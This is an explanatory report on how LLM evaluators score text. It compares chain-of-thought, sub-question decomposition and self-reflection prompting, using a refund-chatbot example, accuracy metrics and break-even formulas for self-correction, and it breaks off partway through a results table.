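# Combining self-reflection with chain-of-thought prompting in LLM evaluators

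## How an LLM evaluator works and what the two techniques add

An LLM evaluator, which many papers call a judge, is a large language model (LLM) that follows instructions in a prompt to score or compare pieces of text, usually written by another language model. Developers use LLM evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures miss much of what matters in an open-ended answer. Two prompting techniques aim to make the evaluator's final verdict more accurate. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason through sub-questions before it gives the verdict. Self-reflection has it criticise its own assessment and revise it where needed. Developers can use either technique alone, but the argument for combining them is that each makes up for a weakness in the other.

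Suppose a customer who has just received headphones asks an online shop's support chatbot how long she has to return them for a refund. The chatbot replies, "Thanks so much for getting in touch! You have 30 days from delivery to return your headphones for a full refund. Just print a label from your account page and drop the parcel at any post office." The reply is polite and fluent, but it is wrong because the shop's policy allows 30 days for clothing and shoes and only 14 for electronics. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that score a text by the words it shares with a reference answer, would barely penalize the mistake, since the wrong sentence differs from the right one by a single number. A language model can in principle compare the reply with the policy and find the conflict.

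Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the evaluation process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the surrounding prompt, ⊕ combines them, P is the model's probability distribution over possible text, and E is the resulting evaluation. The formula makes clear that the prompt is part of the evaluator. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, accordingly count each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate judge. Because the model draws its output from a distribution, the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs.

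A reward model learns from training data to give a response a numerical score. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the training data fix a reward model's criteria and it usually gives no explanation, whereas a prompted evaluator receives its criteria when it is used. Techniques that make the model write out reasoning or criticism need an evaluator that writes text, so they apply to prompted evaluators.

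LLM evaluators were used early on for benchmarks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded chat assistants on 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Developers can also use an evaluator's verdicts in training, to reward a model's better answers or to select the data it learns from. The evaluator's mistakes then pass into the model. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of verdicts in several stages of model development. In safety testing, the evaluator reads a model's outputs and flags the dangerous ones. Biskupski and Kleber's test sets, for instance, include answers that encourage physical harm, answers that expose personal information, and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

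### Scoring one answer and comparing two

In single-answer, or pointwise, scoring, the evaluator sees one answer and returns a score or a label. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with a line for reasoning above the line for the score. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. For example, if a rival chatbot answers the headphones question with a curt but correct "14 days from delivery," a pairwise evaluator has to compare that with the first chatbot's reply, which is warm and detailed but wrong.

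Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Single scores avoid that, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The choice often depends on the purpose. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preference data, and single scores with tasks that need an absolute standard, such as grading against a rubric. The shop needs an absolute standard because it wants to know whether a reply is fit to send, not just whether it is better than another reply.

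Either format can include reference material, such as a model answer or, here, the refund policy. Without the policy in the prompt, the evaluator could only guess at the shop's refund period, and neither reasoning nor self-criticism would supply the missing fact.

Comparing answers also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt, for example because it comes first. Verbosity bias, which can also affect single scores, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when it is no clearer or more accurate. To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. An evaluator fails the test if it prefers the padded version. In the refund case, both biases could favour the wrong reply, which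 is much longer and might also come first.

### Chain-of-thought, decomposition and self-reflection

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the prompting method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, and the model followed the pattern on new problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour without examples. The reasoning must come before the verdict to influence it, because a language model produces its text from beginning to end. An explanation written afterwards can only justify the verdict already given. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer, the gain from chain-of-thought disappeared.

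In free reasoning, the simplest form of chain-of-thought prompting for an evaluator, the model explains its reasoning and then decides. Some prompts specify the first step. The "Arena-Hard" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, first writes its own answer to the question and then analyses the two candidates, while the "Vanilla" judge names a winner without explanation. Apart from any specified first step, the model chooses what to examine. When judging the refund reply, it might write sensibly about tone and clarity but never check the number of days.

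Decomposition removes that choice by splitting one evaluation into sub-questions or criteria, having the model answer each separately, and combining the answers. *Prosa* (2026), which evaluates chatbots on real Portuguese-language conversations, gives the usual reason, that a verdict on one criterion is easier to get right than a single overall score, which requires the judge to combine many dimensions into one number.

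Combining the answers needs as much care as writing the questions. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for this kind of evaluation, defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions and its pass rate as the share of "yes" answers. A checklist for the refund reply might have four questions: whether it is polite, whether it addresses what the customer asked, whether its refund period matches the policy, and whether it explains how to return the goods. An evaluator that answers all four correctly gives three yeses and a no, a pass rate of 0.75. A shop with a threshold of 0.7 would send the wrong reply even though the evaluator had found the error. Weighting the questions can prevent this. If the question about the refund period has a weight of 100 and the others 20 each, the score is 60/160, or 0.375, which is below the threshold. *SCALES* (2026) uses a small model, trained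 beforehand, to turn the pattern of yes and no answers into a judgment.

In a paper's title or results, "chain-of-thought" may mean free reasoning, fixed sub-questions, or something else. Gu and colleagues distinguish decomposing steps, where one prompt lists the stages of an evaluation (read the summary, identify its topic, check the flow, give a score), from decomposing criteria, where separate prompts assess separate qualities and a later step merges the results. Only the second is decomposition in the sense used here; a list of steps is closer to free reasoning with some guidance. Biskupski and Kleber's "Chain of Thought" prompt adds worked examples of judgments to their detailed-criteria prompt, which already requires an explanation before the verdict. Comparing the two prompts therefore measures the effect of the examples and provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

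Self-reflection means that the evaluator criticises its own assessment and may revise it. The pattern comes from research on models that write answers. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafts an output, gives feedback on the draft and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each stage. It repeats the feedback and rewriting until it meets a stopping condition. For an evaluator, the draft is a verdict and the reasons for it.

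Papers often treat two versions of self-reflection as one. In the first, a single prompt tells the model to reflect, and it judges and criticises within one response. Biskupski and Kleber's self-assessment prompt has the model write its own reply to the user's question, compare the reply under evaluation with it, look for errors in its own evaluation, and then give the verdict. Because this prompt combines reflection with writing a reply, a score for the whole prompt cannot separate their effects. In the second version, a new call gives the model the original task and its full first output. Biskupski and Kleber also tested this version, using a prompt that asks the model to mark the first assessment "correct", or to mark it "not_correct" and supply a new verdict.

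When reflection happens in a second pass, the first verdict stays on record, so researchers can count how many wrong verdicts the review corrects (the correction rate) and how many right ones it makes wrong (the damage rate). Reflection within one response leaves no such record unless the prompt also requires a provisional verdict. Some systems ask the evaluator whether it is sure and discard the verdicts that fail this check, but that does not count as self-reflection here because it filters verdicts without revising them.

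### One refund reply under four prompts

Every prompt below comes with the customer's question, the chatbot's reply, and the policy with its two refund periods. The outputs are invented, and each is one of several that a real model might produce.

For a direct verdict, the prompt can be very short:

> Is this reply acceptable to send? Answer with one word: acceptable or unacceptable.

The evaluator might write "acceptable", but the output wouldn't show whether the model compared the reply with the policy or simply responded to the reply's friendly tone.

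With sub-questions only, the prompt names what to check:

> For each question, give a one-line reason and then yes or no. (1) Is the reply polite? (2) Does it address what the customer asked? (3) Does its refund period match the policy? (4) Does it explain how to return the goods? The reply is acceptable only if all four answers are yes.

The model now has to write something about the refund period. If it reasons carefully, it would give the reason "headphones are electronics, which have 14 days", answer no to question 3, and reach "unacceptable". If it is careless, it might see "30 days" in the policy, write "the policy allows refunds within 30 days", answer yes, and accept the reply. The prompt ensures that the model addresses the question, but the answer may still be wrong.

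With self-reflection only, the model chooses its own grounds and then reviews them:

> Judge whether this reply is acceptable and explain why. Then criticise your assessment, look for errors in it, and revise it if necessary. End with a final verdict.

The evaluator might output: "The reply is warm and gives clear instructions, so it is acceptable. On review, I may have given the tone too much credit, but the instructions are complete. Final verdict: acceptable." The review does criticize the first assessment, but it covers only the points that assessment raised. It could also have checked the refund period, but nothing in the prompt directs it to.

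The combined prompt keeps the four questions and adds a review of each answer:

> Answer the four questions, with reasons. Then check each answer against the policy and look for a reason it might be wrong. Change any answer that does not hold up, then give the verdict.

Here the evaluator might first answer yes to question 3 because of the 30-day line, and then write: "That line covers clothing and shoes. Headphones are electronics, which have 14 days. The answer changes to no. Verdict: unacceptable."

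Other plausible outputs for the same prompts would make the two techniques look less useful. A strong model may catch the error even when it gives only a one-word verdict. A review may also change a correct "no" on question 3 to an incorrect "yes" because 30 days does appear in the policy.

The number of model calls depends on the implementation as well as on the technique. Zhou and Tan's library can put all the questions into one call or make one call for each. *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand code repositories, takes the first course, with a written rationale before each score, and accepts some loss of independence between the answers in return for efficiency. For the four refund questions the counts are:

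| Condition | Everything in one response | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-questions only | 1 | 4 |
| Self-reflection only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 5 with one review of all the answers, 8 with a review of each |

Ordinary code can apply the all-yes rule. If a model merges the answers instead, the decomposed versions with separate calls need one more call. The number of calls also doesn't fully measure the computation required, because a single response with four reasons and four reviews is far longer than a one-word answer, and a second pass has to process the whole first exchange again.

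### How researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy

The usual test of an evaluator compares its verdicts with human labels. The simplest measure is accuracy, or percent agreement, which is the share of items on which the verdict matches the human label. Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. Suppose the shop collects 100 chatbot replies, and a human reader labels 20 of them unacceptable. An evaluator that accepts every reply is 80% accurate but catches none of the unacceptable ones.

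F1 is a common remedy. It combines precision, the share of the evaluator's flags that are right, with recall, the share of the bad replies that it flags. Say another evaluator flags 18 of the 100 replies, 12 of them rightly. Its precision is 12/18, or 0.67, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) ≈ 0.63

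The same evaluator has an accuracy of 86%, from 12 correct flags and 74 correct acceptances. This is much higher than its F1 of 0.63, even though it lets 8 of 20 bad replies through. The evaluator that accepts everything gets an F1 of zero. But F1 depends on which label counts as the target. If the target is "acceptable" instead of "unacceptable", the F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.91 even though the verdicts are the same. Biskupski and Kleber reduce the problem by including similar numbers of harmful and harmless items in each test set.

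Another correction, Cohen's kappa, discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. In the refund example, chance alone would produce about 69% agreement, so the observed 86% gives a kappa of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a judge and a human reader put 39 of 50 items into the same category, which is 78% agreement but a kappa of 0.633.

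For pairwise judging, researchers also measure consistency. They run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues treat an inconsistent pair as a tie, so an answer wins only if the evaluator picks it in both orders. The procedure doubles the number of calls, but it is cheap because it needs no human labels. Without those labels, it cannot show whether the evaluator's choices are correct. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, even when the longer answer is wrong.

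Accuracy, F1 and kappa all treat the human labels as correct, but in many studies only a few people produced those labels. One annotator labelled all 534 items in Biskupski and Kleber's test sets, and the human reader of the 50 items above was one of the paper's own authors. With a single annotator, nobody can tell the evaluator's errors from the annotator's. If the annotator mislabels one item in ten, a perfect evaluator scores 90%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the annotator can score higher. Differences of a point or two between prompts then mean very little. Some studies are more careful, such as *PQR* (2026), which tests shopping assistants and had three experts discuss each case until they agreed. Its evaluator reached about 77% accuracy and an F1 of about 80% against the agreed labels.

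Careful raters also disagree. On the first question of each conversation, Zheng and colleagues' human experts agreed with each other in 81% of comparisons where neither called a tie. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points to instructions that allow several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads them. Whether the chatbot's refund period matches the policy has one right answer, but whether the reply is "helpful" depends on the reader, because one may count manner and practical detail while another thinks a wrong deadline makes the rest worthless. A study with one annotator treats that person's reading as the only correct one.

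More annotators allow a fairer comparison. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three people and 50 to 100 items. They leave out each person in turn and test whether the evaluator matches the remaining people about as well as the absent person did. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extend the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. They explain that a score is hard to interpret on its own because individual humans do not fully agree with the majority label either, so the highest score one could reasonably expect varies by task and is often unknown. An F1 of 0.80 might be poor on the refund-period question but close to the highest score one could reasonably expect on helpfulness.

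## The argument for combining them: breadth, depth and how each fails alone

An evaluator can miss a flaw in two ways. It may never look at the relevant point, as when it judges the refund reply on tone and clarity alone. Or it may look and get the point wrong, as when it finds "30 days" in the policy and stops there. The case for combining the techniques assigns one technique to each kind of miss. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

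1. A reliable verdict needs breadth (the evaluation examines the considerations that matter) and depth (it checks each one well enough to get it right).
2. Sub-questions give breadth, because the prompt names what to examine. They don't guarantee depth, because the model may answer each question superficially and never revisit an early mistake.
3. Self-reflection gives depth, because the model tests a finding it has already made. It doesn't guarantee breadth, because the review may fixate on one point, miss what the first pass never raised, or find new reasons for the old verdict.
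4. Each technique keeps its benefit when the other is present, and the combination adds no errors that cancel the gain.
5. Therefore an evaluator that uses both is more accurate than one that uses either alone.

A small model makes the argument easier to test. Take replies with one serious flaw. Let b be the probability that the evaluator examines the flawed point, and d the probability that it judges the point correctly once it looks. It then catches the flaw with probability b × d. With invented numbers:

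| Condition | b | d | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 0.60 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Sub-questions only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Self-reflection only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

In the model, self-reflection adds 12 percentage points without sub-questions and 19 with them, since a careful check is worth more when the evaluator is looking at the right thing. The difference between these gains is the prediction to test. A top score for the combined prompt wouldn't confirm it, because the two techniques may only be adding separate benefits. The model also ignores good replies, so an evaluator that rejects everything would get a perfect score by catching every flaw.

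The full argument for prompted evaluators is informal, though published work supplies parts of it. Instacart's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* remarks that a single pass may limit depth. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the breadth-and-depth mapping. It describes criticising a critique as a depth-first search and splitting a task into parts as a breadth-first one, but it presents the two as alternatives.

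They also tested the depth premise's assumption that reviewing a critique is easier than writing one. On 64 high-school mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when they answered directly, 83% when they compared two earlier answers, and 91% when they also had two critiques of those answers. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about as much effort as the procedure with critiques, reached 82%. Language models struggled to benefit from the same procedure. When both earlier answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer in only 1.1% of cases. The human result also applies only partly to self-reflecting evaluators, because they usually have one attempt to review, while the people had two to compare.

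The closest published version of the whole argument is in *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Yang and colleagues found that the usual step-by-step critiques were brief and mostly repeated the solution. To fix this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise one step per call, then write a second critique that either tried another method or criticised the first critique. This combines decomposition with self-reflection, but they used the results to train a smaller critic, so that critic's accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The second critiques corrected 1,303 mistaken first judgments of single steps. However, Yang and colleagues kept only solutions on which every second judgment matched the human labels, so we can't tell from this count how often a second critique replaced a correct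 judgment with a wrong one.

Their opening example suggests that damage is a real possibility. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution calls the smallest integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. A small untrained model accepts the step in two sentences. The trained critic works through the algebra at length, concludes only that y must be even, and rejects the claim as too strong. Yang and colleagues present this judgment as correct, but the claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, and since x is even, k must be odd. So y leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 multiples of 4. The critic failed to apply the condition that x is even. A strict grader could still fault the step for offering no proof, but the critic didn't reject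 it for that reason.

### Neither technique belongs to one side

The premises about breadth and depth describe common prompts, not fixed properties of the techniques. Chain-of-thought can follow a single line of reasoning in depth, as the trained critic's did, and self-reflection can be broad. *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (Costa, Soarez and colleagues, 2026) has a model reason first and then review its reasoning from four preset angles: logical consistency, completeness of information, bias and ethics, and alternative solutions. When reviewing for completeness, the model looks specifically for what its first pass missed.

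Labels can hide how much the techniques overlap. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a judge first "reflects" on each summary's informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency, then compares two summaries on each criterion. The judge has no verdict to criticise when it reflects, so this step is closer to decomposition than to self-reflection.

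Sub-questions cover only the points that someone thought to list. Suppose the shop accepts returns by courier but not by post, and the refund reply tells the customer to use "any post office". The four-question checklist covers whether the reply explains how to return the goods, but not whether the explanation is right. Self-reflection might catch the error if it included a check for what the list left out, and it would then be repairing a failure of breadth. Another remedy is to write new questions for each case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, distinguishes such questions from fixed dimensions applied to every item, and warns that decomposition is not always the better choice.

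Asking a model to criticize itself also does not guarantee that it will test anything. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies passages in which a model appears to reconsider its earlier reasoning but only affirms it. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models that repeatedly evaluated their own output without outside input increasingly rephrased their earlier conclusions. A broader review may not help either. A pilot in *ReFlect* (2026) inserted a five-point self-check, covering consistency and assumptions among other things, after every three steps of a model's work. The outputs grew longer and more structured, but the answers did not improve. The pilot was small, with ten problems for each combination of model, method and domain, and its models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

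To test the prompts fairly, researchers therefore need to record which considerations each prompt leads the model to raise and which of the resulting findings the model rechecks, rather than rely on the prompts' names.

### When breadth and depth compete for the same budget

If one response has room for 400 words of reasoning, four questions get about 100 words each and ten get 40. Yang and colleagues found that when they requested critiques of a whole solution in one pass, the critique of each step tended to be too brief, so they made a separate call for every step. With separate calls, adding a tenth question doesn't shorten the reasoning on the other nine, though it still adds time and expense. A company that audits 100 replies a week can probably have both breadth and depth, but one that screens every reply while the customer waits may have to choose.

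A fixed number of calls forces a similar choice. Eight calls could cover the four refund questions with a review of each, eight questions with no review, or eight direct verdicts decided by majority vote. If researchers compare the combined prompt only with a single direct verdict, they can't tell whether the combination helped or whether any other use of eight calls would have done as well.

The calls also needn't be divided equally among items. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send more of them to the items whose scores vary most from run to run, which reduces the worst error in the estimated scores for the same total number of calls. Repeated scoring reduces random error but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If an evaluator misreads the refund policy the same way every time, its scores for that item don't vary, so this method would give the item few extra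 calls.

### A second pass brings no new evidence

When a model reviews its own verdict, it sees the original prompt and its first output. It produced that output from the prompt, so the output adds no facts about the shop's policy or the customer's order. Any improvement has to come from thinking the model didn't do on the first pass, such as rereading a line it had skipped, comparing two passages, or trying another method.

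A second reading can still improve the first verdict, because that verdict is one sample from many possible outputs and the model may have reasoned little about the point that matters. In the refund case, the policy's line about electronics is in the prompt, so the model may catch it on a second reading. Rereading wouldn't help if the policy were missing from the prompt.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how missing evidence affects a judge by giving it an answer with or without the source material. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost. Given only this answer, the judge found no error in any of three runs. It flagged the answer when it was also given the passages, one of which included a price range per square foot.

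The pattern held on 1,100 claims with human labels. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good ones left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Without the documents, the most expensive judge scored about the same as the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much. Kumar and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal can't add information about its source. They caution that a judge also has general knowledge from training, and that three judges with similar scores don't establish a limit for all judges.

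Their main comparison varies the evidence, not the number of passes, so it is relevant to self-reflection only through the shared principle. Two of their other tests are more directly relevant. Having a judge restate the source before judging summaries lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, so extra processing of the same material can make judgments worse. They also told models to revise their own answers without feedback. Where the model could reread a list of instructions, it fixed more violations than it caused, but on arithmetic it changed 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a finished calculation gives the model nothing further to consult. If so, reviewing the refund period, which the model can check against the policy, is more likely to help than reviewing whether the reply sounds helpful.

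A review that searches a database or runs a calculation brings in new evidence, so its success wouldn't show that self-reflection alone works. In *The Mirror Loop*, one such outside check produced a temporary recovery.

### When a review improves accuracy

Let a be the accuracy of the first verdicts, c the correction rate and m the damage rate. A share 1 − a of the verdicts is wrong at first, and the review corrects a fraction c of them. A share a is right, and the review spoils a fraction m of those. So:

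final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − am

The review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than am, or equivalently if c/m is greater than a/(1 − a).

Even a review that is six times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one (c = 0.30, m = 0.05) can lower accuracy if the evaluator is already strong. For a weaker evaluator with 60 of 100 first verdicts right, the review corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69. If 90 are right, it corrects 3 and spoils 4.5 on average, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885.

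| First accuracy | c/m needed to break even | Final accuracy with c = 0.30, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.690 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.788 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.885 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.918 |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that when first answers are 95% accurate, no correction rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls this a base-rate effect and measures both gains and losses across 29 models that revised their own answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that self-reflection in ChatGPT was more often harmful where the first answers were reliably right and helped on harder questions, which fits the formula.

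The formula is exact for any set of verdicts when c and m are measured on that set, but it can't predict results on the next set unless the rates stay the same. Both rates depend on the task and on the wording of the review prompt. In Zhang's comparison of prompts, more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Accuracy before and after a review isn't enough to work out how often the review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich works through a published test in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after self-correction. The model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. Only a record of each item before and after the review would show which happened. For an evaluator, that record has to show whether its verdict was right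 each time, not whether the chatbot's reply was right.

Repeating the review doesn't escape the break-even condition. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a recursion for successive rounds which, in the notation used here, is:

next accuracy = (1 − m − c) × current accuracy + c

If c and m stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches c/(c + m) regardless of where it starts. With the rates above, that limit is 0.857, so repeated rounds would raise the accuracy of an evaluator that starts at 0.60 but lower that of one that starts at 0.90. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because later rounds may only repeat earlier ones.

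A developer can also limit review to verdicts in which the model has low confidence, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) extends the formula to this case. Suppose that at a first accuracy of 0.90, the trigger selects 70% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones. With the same c and m, the review gains 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.021 and loses 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.009, so accuracy rises to 0.912 instead of falling to 0.885. But low-confidence right verdicts may be unusually easy to overturn. If the damage rate among them is 0.15, the loss grows to 0.027 and the review lowers accuracy again.

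### What each extra question costs

Sub-questions also introduce errors of their own. Suppose a reply is good, the evaluator asks ten questions about it, and each question has a 5% chance of getting a "no" that should be a "yes". If the errors are independent and any "no" fails the reply, it passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The evaluator wrongly fails about 40% of good replies, even though each answer is 95% accurate.

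The developer could require two "no" answers before failing a reply. That cuts the share of good replies wrongly failed to about 9%, but it also passes most replies with a single real flaw. If the relevant question catches the flaw 80% of the time, the two-answer rule fails only 31% of such replies, while the strict rule fails 87% (some of them because of a false alarm on another question). Another option is a pass rate, which *Prosa* describes in the earlier benchmark InfoBench. It averages 0.95 for good replies regardless of the number of questions, but it can let a fatal flaw through, as in the refund example. As a compromise, the developer could let a few questions decide the verdict and use the rest for information. With two decisive questions out of ten, the evaluator wrongly fails about 10% of good replies.

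Adding self-reflection here, so that the evaluator can catch its own false alarms, can make the results worse. Each sub-answer on a good reply is already 95% accurate, so by the break-even formula a review helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. If it corrects 30% of wrong answers (c = 0.30) and changes 5% of right ones (m = 0.05), reviewing all ten answers lowers their accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9175 and raises the share of good replies wrongly failed from 40% to 58%. The easier decomposition makes each question, the harder it is for a review to improve the answers. This challenges the premise that each technique keeps its benefit when the other is present.

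Reviewing only the "no" answers avoids that damage. With the same correction rate, the evaluator wrongly fails about 30% of good replies. But it never rechecks a careless "yes", which was the error that mattered in the refund example, where the evaluator got the refund period wrong.

All these figures hold only if errors are independent. The strict rule wrongly fails 5% of good replies if the ten questions always raise false alarms on the same ones, and 50% if they never do. Overlap means fewer good replies are wrongly failed, but questions that share their mistakes also add less protection against missed flaws.

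Separate calls remove only some of the overlap. *Thomson* (2026) describes DeCE, which judges legal answers by splitting the evaluation into two parts and prompting the judge separately for each, so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. But the same model still makes both judgments. If an evaluator wrongly classes headphones as clothing, it may make the same error in every sub-question and in the review.

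## Experiments on reasoning and sub-questions without self-reflection

If written reasoning and sub-questions make an evaluator more accurate, they should do so even without self-reflection. Researchers have tested this since 2023, usually by changing one part of a prompt and measuring how closely the evaluator's verdicts match human ones. Most of these experiments score only the final verdict, so they can show that a prompt helps, but not whether the evaluator considered more points or judged each point better.

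### G-Eval and its generated steps

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced an evaluator that later papers often use as a baseline. The developer writes a task description and defines one quality to score, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt ends with "Evaluation Steps:", and the model completes it with a numbered list. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. G-Eval puts the same list into the prompt for every summary and asks for a score with no explanation.

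Liu, Iter and colleagues also changed how the score is calculated. A model asked for a number from 1 to 5 tends to give the same whole number, often 3, to most texts, which produces many ties. G-Eval instead weights each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the summary's score averages to 3.4. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 scores per summary and used the frequency of each score as its probability.

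They called the generated steps a chain of thought, but the model writes them before it sees any summary and writes nothing about a summary before scoring it. This report therefore classes the steps as extra instructions.

The steps had only a small effect. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, the average Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.) The steps raised the correlation for all four qualities, by 0.009 to 0.023.

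In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked whether differences this small were reliable and whether they would appear with another model. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies with human ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply draws on the facts supplied). They measured Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of the rankings.

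On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450 and helped less on consistency and relevance, but they lowered the correlation for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, they made almost no difference to the correlations for three qualities and lowered the one for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee noticed that the generated steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt. Such steps don't broaden the evaluation because they give the evaluator nothing new to consider.

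### Reasoning about the answer itself

The same paper also tested chain-of-thought in the ordinary sense, where the model writes about the text it is judging. Chiang and Lee kept the task description and criteria fixed, left out the generated steps, and varied only the instruction about what to output. Averaging their Pearson correlations over the four qualities in each set gives:

| Output instruction | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
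|---|---|---|
| Give only a number | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Answer freely | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.52 | 0.60 |

ChatGPT's ratings matched human ratings best when it analysed before rating, but much of the gain over the "only a number" instruction cannot come from the analysis. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it mostly returned a bare number, and those numbers still matched human ratings better than the ones it gave under that instruction. Rating first and explaining afterwards meant the rating came before any written reasoning, but this order still produced about 85% of the full gain on SummEval and about 60% on Topical-Chat.

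In Wei and colleagues' problem-solving experiments, by contrast, reasoning gave no benefit when it came after the answer. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating afterward gives one that is easier to explain. Putting the reasoning before the rating instead of after it adds only about 0.03 to the gain on SummEval and 0.07 on Topical-Chat, and they did not find either order significantly better.

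In *SEEval*, Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and added their own method. Before evaluating anything, the model writes an explanation of the evaluation task, covering what the description means, what is new in it, and how it relates to the model's existing knowledge. It writes one explanation for each quality, which then goes into the prompt for every item. This is not self-reflection as defined here, because there is no assessment yet to criticise. The results below come from a single run per item, with Pearson correlations for Topical-Chat and Spearman correlations for SummEval.

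| Model | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Analyse, then rate | SEEval | SummEval: G-Eval | Analyse, then rate | SEEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.575 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
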